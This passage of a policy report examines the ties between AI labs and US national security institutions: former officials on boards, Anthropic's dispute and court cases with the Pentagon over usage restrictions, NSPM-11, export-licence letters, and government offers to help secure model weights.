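On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Secretary of the Army two months earlier. He will advise the company and its partners on national security, and OpenAI expects him to help its teams understand what security institutions need. Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's agreements with the Pentagon, had worked for several senior defence officials before she joined in February 2024, according to *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex*.

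At Anthropic, the most powerful outsiders sit on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's directors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, named four trustees as of October. Two have security backgrounds:

- **Richard Fontaine** runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.
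- **Christopher Stubbs** is a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defence and technology.

The others are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who worked in the Obama White House, joined the trust in January and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. That job includes managing relations with the US government, as Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Chris Liddell, a senior official in the first Trump administration, joined Anthropic's board in February.

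Anthropic also has a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* (Intelligence Community News, August 2025) lists its 11 founding members, who included a former deputy director of the CIA, a former acting defence secretary and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Two others had run the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency that helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the council would help it find national security uses for AI and deepen its partnerships with the government. Reuters noted at the time that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar council.

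Other technology companies have made comparable appointments. Amazon, which hosts Claude for government customers, put Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, on its board in 2020. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired general who had commanded US forces in North America, joined SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft hired Lisa Monaco, a former deputy attorney general, to run its global affairs in 2025. Eric Schmidt became chair of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board in 2016 while he was on the board of Google's parent company, where he remained a director until 2019.

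Most former officials at AI companies have no intelligence background. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes such moves, counted 98 former senior Biden administration staff at AI companies and later put the total above 100. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, more than any other AI company on the group's list. These figures cover the whole executive branch, so they are a poor measure of a lab's ties to intelligence and defence agencies.

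### What a director can see and do

OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are Delaware corporations. Their directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and the duty of loyalty includes keeping its secrets. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. A director can therefore ask to see security plans, test results and the schedule for the next model.

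Directors may have a duty to ask about security. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to their business. The theft of model weights is plausibly one of those risks for an AI lab. A director could satisfy that duty by reading audits and questioning the security team, and could not easily argue that it requires having a copy of the weights.

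The other roles carry different powers:

| Role | What the person can decide | What the person is likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Company director | Votes on strategy, budgets and the choice of chief executive | Board papers, including security and product plans |
| Member of OpenAI's safety committee | With the other members, can require fixes or delay a release | Evidence about unreleased models and their safeguards |
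| Anthropic trustee | With the other trustees, elects and removes a majority of directors | Whatever the company shares when it asks for advice |
| Anthropic advisory council member | Nothing binding | Whatever the company chooses to share |

The third row is partly a guess because the trust agreement is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The agreement could give trustees information rights that outsiders don't know about.

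Nakasone has no duty to report to the government about OpenAI, unlike the outside directors of some foreign-owned cleared companies. If he secretly passed OpenAI's plans to the NSA, he would breach his duty of loyalty. He could openly argue that the company should cooperate with the agency, since directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the public interest as well as shareholders' profits. The board could then vote on whether to cooperate.

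### The rules for former officials

A former official remains bound by old secrecy agreements and may keep a clearance. It is not publicly known whether Nakasone has one.

Several laws also restrict what former officials may do for a new employer:

| Law | Whom it covers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 207 | Former federal officials | A permanent ban on trying to influence the government, for someone else, on a specific matter such as a contract that they worked on; senior officials also can't lobby their old department for a year |
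| Section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorisation act | Generals, admirals and senior Pentagon civilians | No lobbying the Pentagon for one or two years, depending on rank |
| 41 U.S.C. § 2104 | Officials with key roles in contracts worth more than $10 million | No pay from the contractor for a year |
| Section 847 of the 2008 defence authorisation act | Senior Pentagon officials who worked on large purchases | For two years, must ask for a written ethics opinion before taking pay from a defence contractor |
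| 50 U.S.C. § 3073a | Former intelligence staff | Limits on working for foreign governments, and a duty to report such work |

As a four-star general, Nakasone was subject to a two-year lobbying ban, which still applied when OpenAI won its Pentagon contract in June 2025. Driscoll's ban probably lasts until about September 2028. Neither ban prevented OpenAI from hiring them, and both men could still teach the company how the Pentagon works.

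These laws do little to protect companies from the government, because they are aimed at improper influence on officials. Section 207 covers attempts to influence officials. If an NSA officer phoned a former colleague who now works at a lab and asked about its next model, answering would not normally count as such an attempt. The lab would have to rely on its employee's duty of loyalty or confidentiality agreement.

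Retired career officers who draw military pay remain subject to military law, and the Pentagon can recall them to active duty. Unless it does, they don't take orders from the military about their civilian work.

### People who still work for the government

Some people serve a lab and the state at the same time. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee while working as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

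A footnote in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement says that Christiano will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This appears to refer to his government job, since he could hardly avoid OpenAI matters as a board member. A federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, already forbids officials to work on government matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. Recusal stops Christiano from judging OpenAI's models for the government, but he will still know what he learned at OpenAI when he returns to his government office, so the company depends on him to keep its secrets.

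In June 2025 the US Army appointed Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and executives from Meta and Palantir as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it on technology. A product chief knows a lab's plans in more detail than most directors do, so such part-time service could give officials more insight into the lab than a retired general on its board would.

### The case against these appointments

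Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who revealed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, responded to Nakasone's appointment by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products. He also wrote that there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board (Roytburg, 2024), but offered no evidence that Nakasone had passed anything to the agency. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, argued that OpenAI should not use safety concerns to push through such an appointment.

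Their suspicion has some basis in Nakasone's record. As NSA director, he confirmed in a letter that the agency bought Americans' internet records from commercial brokers without warrants. Senator Ron Wyden published the letter in January 2024. A board member who considers that practice reasonable may be more willing to approve a government request for chat logs, and he could persuade the rest of the board to approve it without having to leak anything.

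The state can also gain extensive access through an informal request. In 1945 Army officers asked the three main American telegraph companies for copies of international telegrams. The companies cooperated, and the programme, known as Shamrock, continued under the NSA until 1975. David Sarnoff, who led RCA, one of the three companies, had been an Army general during the war. His background may have helped, but there is no clear evidence that it was decisive.

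### The case for them

OpenAI explained Nakasone's appointment to its board by saying it needed protection from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors" (Associated Press (2024)). Its announcement listed the model weights among the things it had to secure (OpenAI (2024)). This is a good reason to want Nakasone's advice, because he ran the NSA and knows better than most candidates for a company board how a state steals files from a well-defended network.

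It is a weaker reason to give him a vote on the board. Security engineers protect the weights from day to day, and OpenAI could have hired him as a consultant with much less access. A board seat does let him insist on security spending that managers might resist because security can slow research.

Labs also hire former officials to win government business. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said that hiring Driscoll, the former Army Secretary, continued OpenAI's effort to strengthen its relationship and business with government agencies (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). This commercial motive is enough to explain most of the appointments, without assuming that an intelligence agency planned them.

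Former officials don't necessarily do what the current government wants. Anthropic's advisory council had existed for about six months when the Pentagon moved to blacklist the company. The council didn't prevent the dispute or make Anthropic give in. In October 2026 Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported Anthropic in court, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

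Hiring a former official can even worsen a company's relations with the government. In September 2025 Trump demanded that Microsoft fire Monaco and pointed to the company's government contracts. The government's leverage came from the contracts, but Trump had a reason to use it because Microsoft had hired an official from the previous administration.

### Research on officials who move to industry

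Former defence officials often move to industry. GAO found in 2021 that 14 large defence contractors had employed 1,718 recently departed Pentagon officials in 2019. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, reported in 2023 that 26 of the 32 four-star officers who had retired over five years went to work for the arms industry in some capacity. When about 80% of a group takes such jobs, one more appointment is very weak evidence that an agency arranged it.

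Economists have mostly studied what companies gain from hiring former officials. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying for the connection as well as expertise. Connections inside agencies probably also lose value when people leave. Trump fired Nakasone's successor at the NSA in April 2025, and Driscoll resigned after reportedly clashing with the defence secretary.

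Other studies examine how the prospect of a private job affects serving officials. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who moved to private firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show off their skills, although some evidence suggested the opposite. An official who hopes to work for a lab might therefore go easy on it, or try to impress it with rigorous work.

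All these studies concern companies' influence over government. They don't measure whether agencies learn companies' secrets from former officials who work there, which would be much harder to study because neither side would record the conversation. The research therefore gives far more support to the worry that labs gain favourable treatment than to Snowden's worry.

### What would be evidence of access to weights

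The appointment of a former official is not evidence that a government has a lab's weights. A director has no login to the storage system by virtue of the job, and the file is far too large to pass on in conversation. Stronger evidence would include:

- access logs showing that a director or an agency had opened or copied the file
- a contract or delivery record that transferred the weights, like the public record of OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos
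- board minutes recording a government request for a copy and the board's approval
- sworn testimony from an employee who had carried out or seen the transfer
- a copy on a government machine that the lab had not supplied

Informal insight would leave less of a trace. A lab could make it easier to detect by requiring directors, trustees and advisers to report any contact in which an official asks about the lab's models or security. Someone outside that group could review the reports. The lab could also publish which of these people hold clearances or paid government posts, as far as secrecy rules allow.

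## What happens when a lab refuses the government's terms

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026, it had a Top Secret facility clearance, a model on classified networks, and former defence and intelligence officials among its advisers. The next day, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions.

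### The two limits

By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system can choose a target and fire without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that both bans had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, including when DCSA cleared the company.

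The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

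Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Officials also cited two incidents. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

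### The ultimatum and the response

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Forcing the company to supply Claude because the military needed it would be hard to reconcile with declaring the company a supply chain risk.

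Amodei publicly refused the government's terms on 26 February. Trump's order came at 3:47 p.m. the next day. It gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. As worded, this would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude in its payroll department.

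Agencies complied quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending its use of Claude. NNSA, which had worked with Anthropic on nuclear safeguards, sent the company stop-work orders.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

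### What the Pentagon did not ask for

The Pentagon demanded different terms of use but, as far as the public record shows, not Anthropic's weights. Hegseth's post called for "full, unrestricted access" to the company's models for every lawful purpose, which could cover the weights if read alone. But the court's detailed account of the talks concerns permitted uses and describes no request for the weights, for Anthropic's training methods or for a right to inspect the company.

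The Pentagon also had less need than an ordinary customer to ask for the weights, because Claude already ran on machines that Anthropic couldn't access. Michael's memorandum mentions weights, but as something Anthropic could alter in a later version.

Even if the Pentagon had gotten the clause it wanted, Claude would still have refused some lawful requests, because contract terms don't remove refusals that Anthropic has trained into the model. To remove them, the Pentagon would have needed a differently trained model, like the "minimal refusal" version described in the disputed draft of OpenAI's contract.

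### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth used two laws that give the risk similar names but define it differently. Congress required challenges under the second law to go directly to a Washington appeals court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| Matter | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
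| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the company from work on national security systems | Refuse it contracts, and subcontracts for the department's work |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August, 2026 | Upheld on 25 September, 2026, by two votes to one |

The first ruling came in the California case. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic and the first designation. Her ruling restored the position as of the morning of 27 February but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude (Lin, 2026). According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood. He was right about the second designation, which Lin's case did not cover.

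Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the second designation, but the court refused on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict.

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then, the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. In a four-page memorandum written after the public announcements, Michael said the risk had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government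 had punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the broader law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Bot Mutiny reports that the judges held that an honest motive makes no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's inability to reach deployed models didn't help its case either, because it trains every new version and the Pentagon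 can't keep using models "trapped in amber".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so that it covers deception but not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Given the majority's reasoning, her warning seems right. Every lab trains its models to behave in some ways and not others, so they all "manipulate" their products in this sense. The law still requires the Pentagon to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority accepted a complete break with Anthropic because examining each use of Claude would have been slow and expensive.

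The courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without being punished. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when the company rejected the contract term. That is good evidence that the refusal caused the break, but it doesn't explain why officials also tried to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and from contractors' private business. Lin's finding of retaliation is most persuasive about those wider measures. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion, and said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the other law.

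### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law remains in force. It covers Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, but doesn't forbid defence contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Some contractors may drop Claude anyway. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that companies assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

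Civilian agencies can use Claude because Judge Lin's ruling blocks most of the agencies she found responsible from carrying out the president's order. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the panel had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample. Even if the court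 agrees to rehear the case, Anthropic could still lose.

### NSPM-11: no off switch for the vendor

On 5 June, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy by signing NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security. Under Section 2(c), agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

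Claude Gov already met most of this requirement, since Anthropic can't reach the deployed model. A model on a lab's own servers would not, because the lab could disconnect it. A contract could forbid that, but section 2(c) covers what a company can do as well as what it promises. Read strictly, it favours putting copies of the weights on machines the lab doesn't control. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic for its weights, but this policy could give the government or its contractors custody of more models.

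It could also conflict with the control that OpenAI says it keeps over its safety filters. If tightening a filter counts as degrading or materially changing the system, OpenAI would need approval to do it.

The penalty is in Section 3(b), which directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others with national security systems to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They must do so as far as the law permits, either "for default", meaning the contractor broke the contract, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The clause also covers subcontractors, so a lab couldn't avoid it by supplying its model through Palantir or a cloud provider.

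Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing threat information. They must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. An agency that badly needed a particular model could keep using it, but the lab would depend on an exception that might lapse the following year.

The trigger for section 3(b) is unclear. The memorandum doesn't define a "pattern", and most of its policies are duties for agencies, so it isn't obvious how a company would act against them. One refusal to sign a contract probably isn't enough, but a lab that insisted on the same two bans in several negotiations might be at greater risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the approach as manufacturing leverage: the government can't build frontier models itself, so it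 uses contracts to shape the behaviour of the companies that can.

### The export-licence letter

A week after NSPM-11, the Commerce Department also put pressure on Anthropic. Its letter of 12 June required an export licence before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune reported that Anthropic took both models offline. The restriction lasted until 30 June.

A different agency sent the letter under a different law, so its timing alone doesn't show that officials were punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. The letter affected the company's products more immediately than the supply chain designation did. Export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to technology as an export, even inside the United States, and a lab with millions of users can't easily check everyone's nationality. The department could have sent such a letter to a lab with no clearance and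 no government contracts.

### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

The government has also used clearances to apply pressure. In November 2020, Trump fired Chris Krebs, the head of the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, after Krebs vouched for the security of the presidential election. By 2025 Krebs was an executive at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. In a memorandum of 9 April that year, Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held. He also ordered them to suspend clearances held by people at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, pending a review of whether those clearances served the national interest.

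The memorandum did not accuse SentinelOne's other staff of mishandling secrets. The company said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it didn't expect a significant effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week after the order, saying he wanted to fight it himself.

SentinelOne suffered little direct damage because little of its work needed clearances. It also lost an executive, though the order did not require it to dismiss him. A lab could suffer more direct damage if only a few cleared engineers could maintain its model on a classified network. The president could stop that work by suspending their clearances, without ending the contract or revoking the company's facility clearance.

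### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the NSA reportedly asked labs to pause a line of research, and the request did not depend on a contract. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the request came after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

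Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, reports that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed this by 4 December. In its public statements that week, the agency discussed the danger to encryption and urged organisations to upgrade.

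On 5 December the two labs published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the labs had paused. So the labs may have refused part of the request, accepted it privately or agreed on something narrower.

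The NSA learned about the research because the labs reported it. That gave officials more insight into unpublished work than the rules for cleared companies do, since those rules don't require labs to report research results. A small team coordinating with the NSA would give the agency a regular view of that work, though these reports don't mention handing over weights. The forum user interstice (2026), who reposted VandeHei's article, highlighted its report that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If so, the agency has more influence over the labs than its published powers suggest.

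Anthropic had been excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain for nine months by then. It still shared sensitive findings with the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, so refusing one set of terms evidently did not end its cooperation on security.

### How much leverage came from classified work

Most of the measures that officials used or threatened do not require a lab to do classified work:

| Measure | Companies it can reach | What happened |
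|---|---|---|
| Removing a model from classified networks | Labs with classified work | About 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers by September |
| Suspending clearances | Companies with cleared staff | Used against Krebs and SentinelOne; no known use against Anthropic |
| Excluding a supplier from Pentagon contracts | Suppliers of information technology, including for unclassified work | In force against Anthropic |
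| Telling all agencies to stop buying | Companies with federal customers | Lin blocked it |
| Forbidding contractors to deal with a company | Companies whose customers also sell to the military | Lin found no legal authority for it |
| Defense Production Act | Companies in general | Threatened, but not used |
| Export-licence requirement | Companies with technology that foreigners use | In force for 18 days |

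Classified work on its own gave the Pentagon little financial leverage over Anthropic. The company's main agreement was capped at $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter if the Pentagon had spent it all. That would have been about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion according to its securities filing.

Anthropic told the California court that the broader measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth millions had already replaced Claude in work for the Food and Drug Administration.

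Classified work still mattered indirectly, by giving the Pentagon a reason to demand new terms and making the D.C. Circuit more reluctant to intervene. A lab that sold only to consumers could not have had this dispute, though it could still have received the Commerce Department's letter.

Working on classified networks also gave Anthropic some leverage. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude and kept negotiating after declaring the company a danger. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government could use Mythos. A lab is in a stronger position to refuse the government's terms when agencies can't easily replace its model.

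### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's business grew after the refusal. Its valuation more than doubled between February and June, and its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. The government cited this growth in court to argue that the designation had done little harm.

Those figures show that a leading lab can withstand losing the Pentagon as a customer. They are much weaker evidence of the harm the government could have done, because Lin had blocked the most damaging measures since March, and she gave the growth figures little weight for that reason. The second designation did apply throughout this period, so the figures are better evidence of the effect of that narrower exclusion, though nobody knows how much faster Anthropic would have grown without it. A smaller lab with a few large defence customers might not have survived long enough to win in court.

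Anthropic's refusal was less effective because other labs were willing to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many vendors to choose from, and OpenAI signed its amendment on the day of the deadline. If several leading labs had insisted on the same bans, the Pentagon would have had to accept the bans or use weaker models.

OpenAI's deal combined a lawful-use clause with some limits on surveillance and weapons. This suggests that the Pentagon objected more to a company deciding what the military may do than to the limits themselves. But OpenAI's published limit on weapons is weaker than the ban Anthropic wanted.

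Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, and several technology trade associations supported Anthropic in court. One of the associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, criticised the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaving contractors less certain of their position. That uncertainty may affect other labs more than Anthropic's financial losses do. A lab that drops a restriction before negotiations begin because of what happened to Anthropic would not appear in any count of refusals.

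## Whether closer state ties make model weights safer

Anthropic shared sensitive findings with the NSA even while the Pentagon was excluding the company. Labs and security agencies both want to keep foreign spies out, and some security specialists think the government should take charge of this. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in November, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, that Washington must treat the labs' security as its own responsibility instead of a private business decision. Whether this would make model weights safer depends on what officials can add to a lab's defences and how many new ways to lose the weights their involvement would create.

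### What labs can't do alone

Foreign governments already try to get their people into American technology companies. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Commercial background checks usually cover criminal records and past jobs, so they can easily miss a spy with a clean record.

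Government investigators also look at debts, foreign contacts and travel. Employment law would restrict a company that tried to do the same. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, an employer that buys an investigative report on someone must disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the person request a copy. These disclosures would warn a suspected spy. If the government did the vetting, it could withhold the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation, though the lab would have to trust it without being able to check it.

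Agencies also have classified intelligence about who is attacking labs and how. They can share it with cleared staff or write an unclassified summary that leaves out the source. They can also lend labs a red team, a group of specialists who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. A red team from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) spent eight months imitating a foreign state's attack on a civilian agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

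Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could defend themselves against highly sophisticated attackers within two to three years at their own expense. Protection against the best-funded states would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies. IFP, an American think tank, wants the NSA and CISA to give labs better techniques for auditing their software, which can run to billions of lines of code. Labs have too little incentive to pay for this level of protection, because they would bear the cost while much of the benefit would go to the rest of the country.

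### How good the evidence is

Gekker and colleagues' agenda, a joint project of the security firm Irregular, RAND and others, drew on more than 20 experts. After a round of interviews, 14 people at a workshop scored possible priorities for importance, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. Government vetting of lab staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked higher, at second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

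The experts also gave high importance to confidential computing (ranked fourth) and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights (eighth). Both could protect weights from the people who run the machines, and a lab could use them without giving officials any access. Only 14 experts gave scores, so small differences in rank mean little.

Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to labs and governments, and two of the three are founders who own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The conflict of interest matters most for the agenda's support for audits and red-teaming, and much less for vetting, which the government would do.

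In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and cleared contractors. They couldn't tell which produced the best security because too little data is public, so the study gives no evidence that cleared contractors protect their secrets better than similar companies outside the system. They did find that regimes work badly when the overseer lacks staff. For example, the office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose sharply. DCSA already had a substantial backlog of clearance investigations when the study came out, and vetting lab staff could add to it.

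The RAND team also proposed four ways to improve security at AI labs. It rated compulsory standards, set by Congress and enforced by inspectors, highest for security and most burdensome, and it rated voluntary cooperation lowest for security. These ratings are the team's judgement, and the team interviewed few current lab employees, but the ratings suggest that a lab can have close ties to the state without getting much protection from them. A regulator could require strong security even at labs that do no classified work.

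### What the government has offered

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 is an offer of voluntary cooperation. The White House text gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until early October to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include:

- threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't do alone
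- better protection for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

The list doesn't include transferring weights, and a lab can decline. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to name their partners or publish the terms, so a partnership could exist without the public knowing. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

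Three days before NSPM-11, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register lists under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, describes how it works:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
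2. A developer can volunteer to find out whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR and Taft place the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, so officials could see a model well over a month before the public does. Some news reports instead placed the 30 days before public release.

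The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported a 60-day deadline for agencies including the Treasury and the NSA. The administration still hadn't published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped labs from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner's title calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but a lab that needs export permission or government contracts might not feel free to refuse.

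### Whether "access" means a copy

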